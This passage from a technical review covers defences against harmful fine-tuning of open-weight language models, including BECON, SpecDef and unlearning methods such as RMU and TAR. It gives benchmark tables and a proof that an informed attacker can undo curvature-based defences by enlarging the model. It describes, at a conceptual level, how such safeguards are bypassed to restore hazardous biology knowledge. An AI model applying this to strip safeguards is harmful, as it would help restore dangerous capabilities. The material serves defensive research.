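| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 24.3 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 51.9 | 52.5 |

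After 100 passes, all four defences were within four points of one another. As in the opening example, a short test and a long one lead to opposite conclusions. Booster, which has no condition-number terms, did slightly better than BECON in every row except the first. The comparison leaves out an undefended model, so it doesn't show how much time any of the defences gained.

RepNoise's low score after 20 passes was largely luck. With two other random seeds it scored 44.4% and 36.9%, while BECON stayed between 24.6% and 27.5% across all three seeds. RepNoise's results also depended heavily on the seed in the earlier re-test.

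BECON's harmful score also rose with the attacker's learning rate, from 1.0% at a low rate to 34.3% at a rate five times higher and 54.5% at the highest rate tested. It resisted full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, with scores below 6%, but those attacks lasted at most five passes. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the method slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

They also combined BECON with NPO, the unlearning method, on Zephyr 7B. A very small attack, relearning on 60 examples, raised accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from about 26% to 36% with BECON and to 63% without it. BECON's effects on ordinary ability were mixed. Llama 2's MMLU accuracy fell by only half a point, but its scores on two tests of science questions and everyday reasoning fell by about four points each.

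### Making every fine-tuning run diverge

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took the idea of slowing an attack to its extreme and examined whether this approach could ever be secure. Domenic Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise.

Their analysis uses the smoothness constant L, the most that the gradient can change per unit of movement in the parameters. L is at least as large as the Hessian's largest singular value. For ordinary gradient descent, the number of steps that guarantees a gradient no longer than ε is

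k = (L‖θ₀ − θ*‖)²/ε²

For the fastest possible method that uses only gradients, the number that guarantees a loss within ε of the minimum, if the loss is convex, is

k = √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/ε) − 1

If L quadruples, the first number grows sixteenfold and the second roughly doubles. These formulas apply to the worst loss function with a given L, so a particular attack may need fewer steps.

A defender could try to slow fine-tuning in three ways. The first is to put the model in a bad local minimum, where the harmful loss is high but every small step raises it. Such minima are rare in large networks and very hard to find, and the randomness of ordinary training can move a model out of them. The second is to increase the distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖, but a pretrained model is already close to good parameters for most tasks. The third is to change the curvature of the loss, which Rosati and colleagues conclude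 is the only practical choice.

They proved a bound that connects curvature to the model's weights. Parts of the Hessian are products of three matrices, A, B and C, where B is one of the model's weight matrices. In simplified form,

σ_max(Hessian) ≥ σ(A) × σ_max(B) × σ(C) × cos φ₁ × cos φ₂

where σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the other two matrices, and φ₁ and φ₂ are the angles between the directions in which neighbouring matrices act. Making σ_max(B) a thousand times larger raises this lower limit a thousandfold, provided the other quantities stay the same. If the directions are at right angles, a cosine is zero and the bound gives no information, so a defender may have to change several layers.

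Their defence, spectral deformation (SpecDef), greatly enlarges the largest singular values of a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. The straight-line model y = abx from the discussion of MAML shows why this affects training. With a = 1 and b = 1, the slope is 1. With a = 1,000 and b = 0.001, the slope is still 1, but at x = 1 the curvature of the loss with respect to b rises from 1 to 1,000,000. An ordinary learning rate then makes b overshoot enormously. An attacker could avoid this in such a small model by using a tiny learning rate, but the other parameters in a language model need larger steps, and Rosati and colleagues report that many language models don't learn at all at rates below about one in a million.

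SpecDef needs no training and took less than 15 seconds on ten layers of gpt-oss-20b. On Llama 3.1 8B, enlarging the singular values by a factor of a billion changed scores on five benchmarks by at most one point. With a factor of 10,000, every attempt to restore unlearned biology knowledge made the model diverge, meaning that its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, at least doubled. This usually happened within about ten steps, and accuracy stayed near or below the level of guessing. Three optimisers that adjust their steps to the curvature also failed once the factor was large enough.

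A smaller factor could leave a model less safe than no defence, because larger gradients can speed up training when the steps are still just small enough to be stable. In tests of harmful fine-tuning, an undefended model took an average of 293 steps to become harmful at the lowest learning rate. With a factor of 10,000, the average was 13 steps, and some runs didn't diverge. Only a factor of one million made every run diverge at all five learning rates.

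The biggest drawback of SpecDef is that it blocks all fine-tuning. Training diverges for a company adapting the model to its own documents, just as it does for an attacker. Many developers publish weights so that others can adapt them, and SpecDef prevents this, although the model remains usable as released. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later work might limit the effect to particular kinds of data, as Zheng and colleagues tried to do.

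### How long earlier defences delayed relearning

Rosati and colleagues also compared earlier defences on one task. They fine-tuned protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to recover hazardous biology knowledge, using five learning rates with three random seeds each, and counted the steps until accuracy passed 60%. The table separates the lowest learning rate from the other four.

| Method | Accuracy before attack (%) | Lowest learning rate | Average steps to pass 60%, other four rates |
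|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.2 | passed 60% after 93 steps | 10–30 |
| ELM | 20.4 | passed 60% after 120 steps | 20–33 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1 | 59.5% after 300 steps | 23–33 |
| RMU | 25.9 | 55.8% after 510 steps | 23–40 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | 46.8% after 510 steps | 30–40 |
| NPO | 28.2 | 50.6% after 510 steps | 40–66 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7 | 44.4% after 510 steps | 50–223 |
| TAR | 29.0 | 30.7% after 510 steps | 66–126 |

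At the lowest learning rate, TAR looks almost perfect. At the other four, its protection lasted between 66 and 126 steps, two to four times as long as that of most other methods, so rehearsing the attack may have helped modestly. Gradient difference, which involves no rehearsal, lasted longer than TAR on average at three of those four rates, though its results varied widely between seeds.

The comparison has weaknesses. TAR's developers had tuned it for Llama 3, the previous version of the model. Fine-tuning also raised the undefended model's accuracy from 48% to more than 60%, so it must have taught the model something beyond what unlearning had hidden, perhaps how to answer this kind of test. Even so, a tester who used only the lowest learning rate would have concluded that five of the seven defences kept accuracy below 60% for more than 500 steps.

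### A limit on slowing an attack

Rosati and colleagues then proved that SpecDef and similar defences can't be secure against an informed attacker. In the first of the proof's two parts, they show that, in a broad class of networks, a defender who keeps the outputs the same can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. This assumes that the training data are bounded and that the network's other components don't amplify signals or their rates of change very much. They argue that common designs, including the transformers behind language models, meet these conditions with some technical additions.

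An attacker who understands the defence can undo the change by making the model larger. If the defence has raised the largest singular value of the weight matrices to M, making the model about k times larger reduces that value to the k-th root of M. If M is one million, a model three times as large brings it down to 100, and one six times as large brings it down to 10. Squaring M only doubles the model size the attacker needs to reach the same value.

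A test supported this, using a fully defended model that SpecDef had already enlarged from 360 million to 876 million parameters. The attacker's model had to be about four times as large for a factor of 100,000, six times for one million and ten times for ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The researchers had only enough computing power to test the attack on Llama 3.1 8B with a single defended layer.

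For a much larger model, a tenfold increase in memory could stop someone with one graphics card. It would not stop a well-funded group, and the cost would still be small compared with training a new model. Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish between safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the protection, and security, where somebody is. They think slowing fine-tuning can help with safety, for example by making it harder to remove a model's safeguards by accident.

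The theorem covers only defences that work by raising curvature, so it does not prove that every defence must fail. The case against the other two ways of slowing an attack rests on earlier research. The attacker also has to know what the defender did.

Rosati and colleagues expect defences that flatten the harmful loss to be even easier to defeat, because low curvature lets an attacker use a higher learning rate. This is compatible with the case for plateaus, because a flat direction slows an attacker only if a steep direction elsewhere keeps the learning rate low. BECON is designed to create both for this reason, but its high harmful scores at higher learning rates suggest that the steep directions weren't steep enough.

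The attacker in the theorem doesn't need meta-learning. In the straight-line example, MAML found a value of a that made an ordinary gradient step the right length. An attacker who understands the defence can restore useful step lengths directly, without an outer loop or a collection of related tasks.

### What the theory leaves open

The theorem doesn't directly address defences that aim to do something other than slow the attacker, such as those based on self-destruction. However, parameters that are both harmful and competent probably still exist near the released ones, because the defender usually starts from a capable model that a short fine-tuning run could make harmful. If an attacker can find a path to those parameters that avoids triggering the self-destruction, what matters is again how long the search takes.

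Rosati and colleagues suggest methods outside training, such as hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running, and functional encryption, which lets someone compute a particular result without seeing all the underlying data. These methods would control what a user can do with the parameters, but they would also make the model less open. The researchers leave testing them to future work.

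The bounds also apply only to the steps needed to lower the loss on a given dataset, not to the work of collecting one that contains the missing knowledge. This matters most for filtered models such as those in *Deep Ignorance*. In the relearning comparison, the strictly filtered model rose from 40.8% to 61.8% in 126 steps at the highest learning rate, but at a lower rate it had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. The 61.8% score is hard to interpret because even the unfiltered version of that model was fairly weak on these questions. Fast convergence on a set of training examples doesn't show that a model has learned a subject, and none of these theorems limits how much data it would need to do so.
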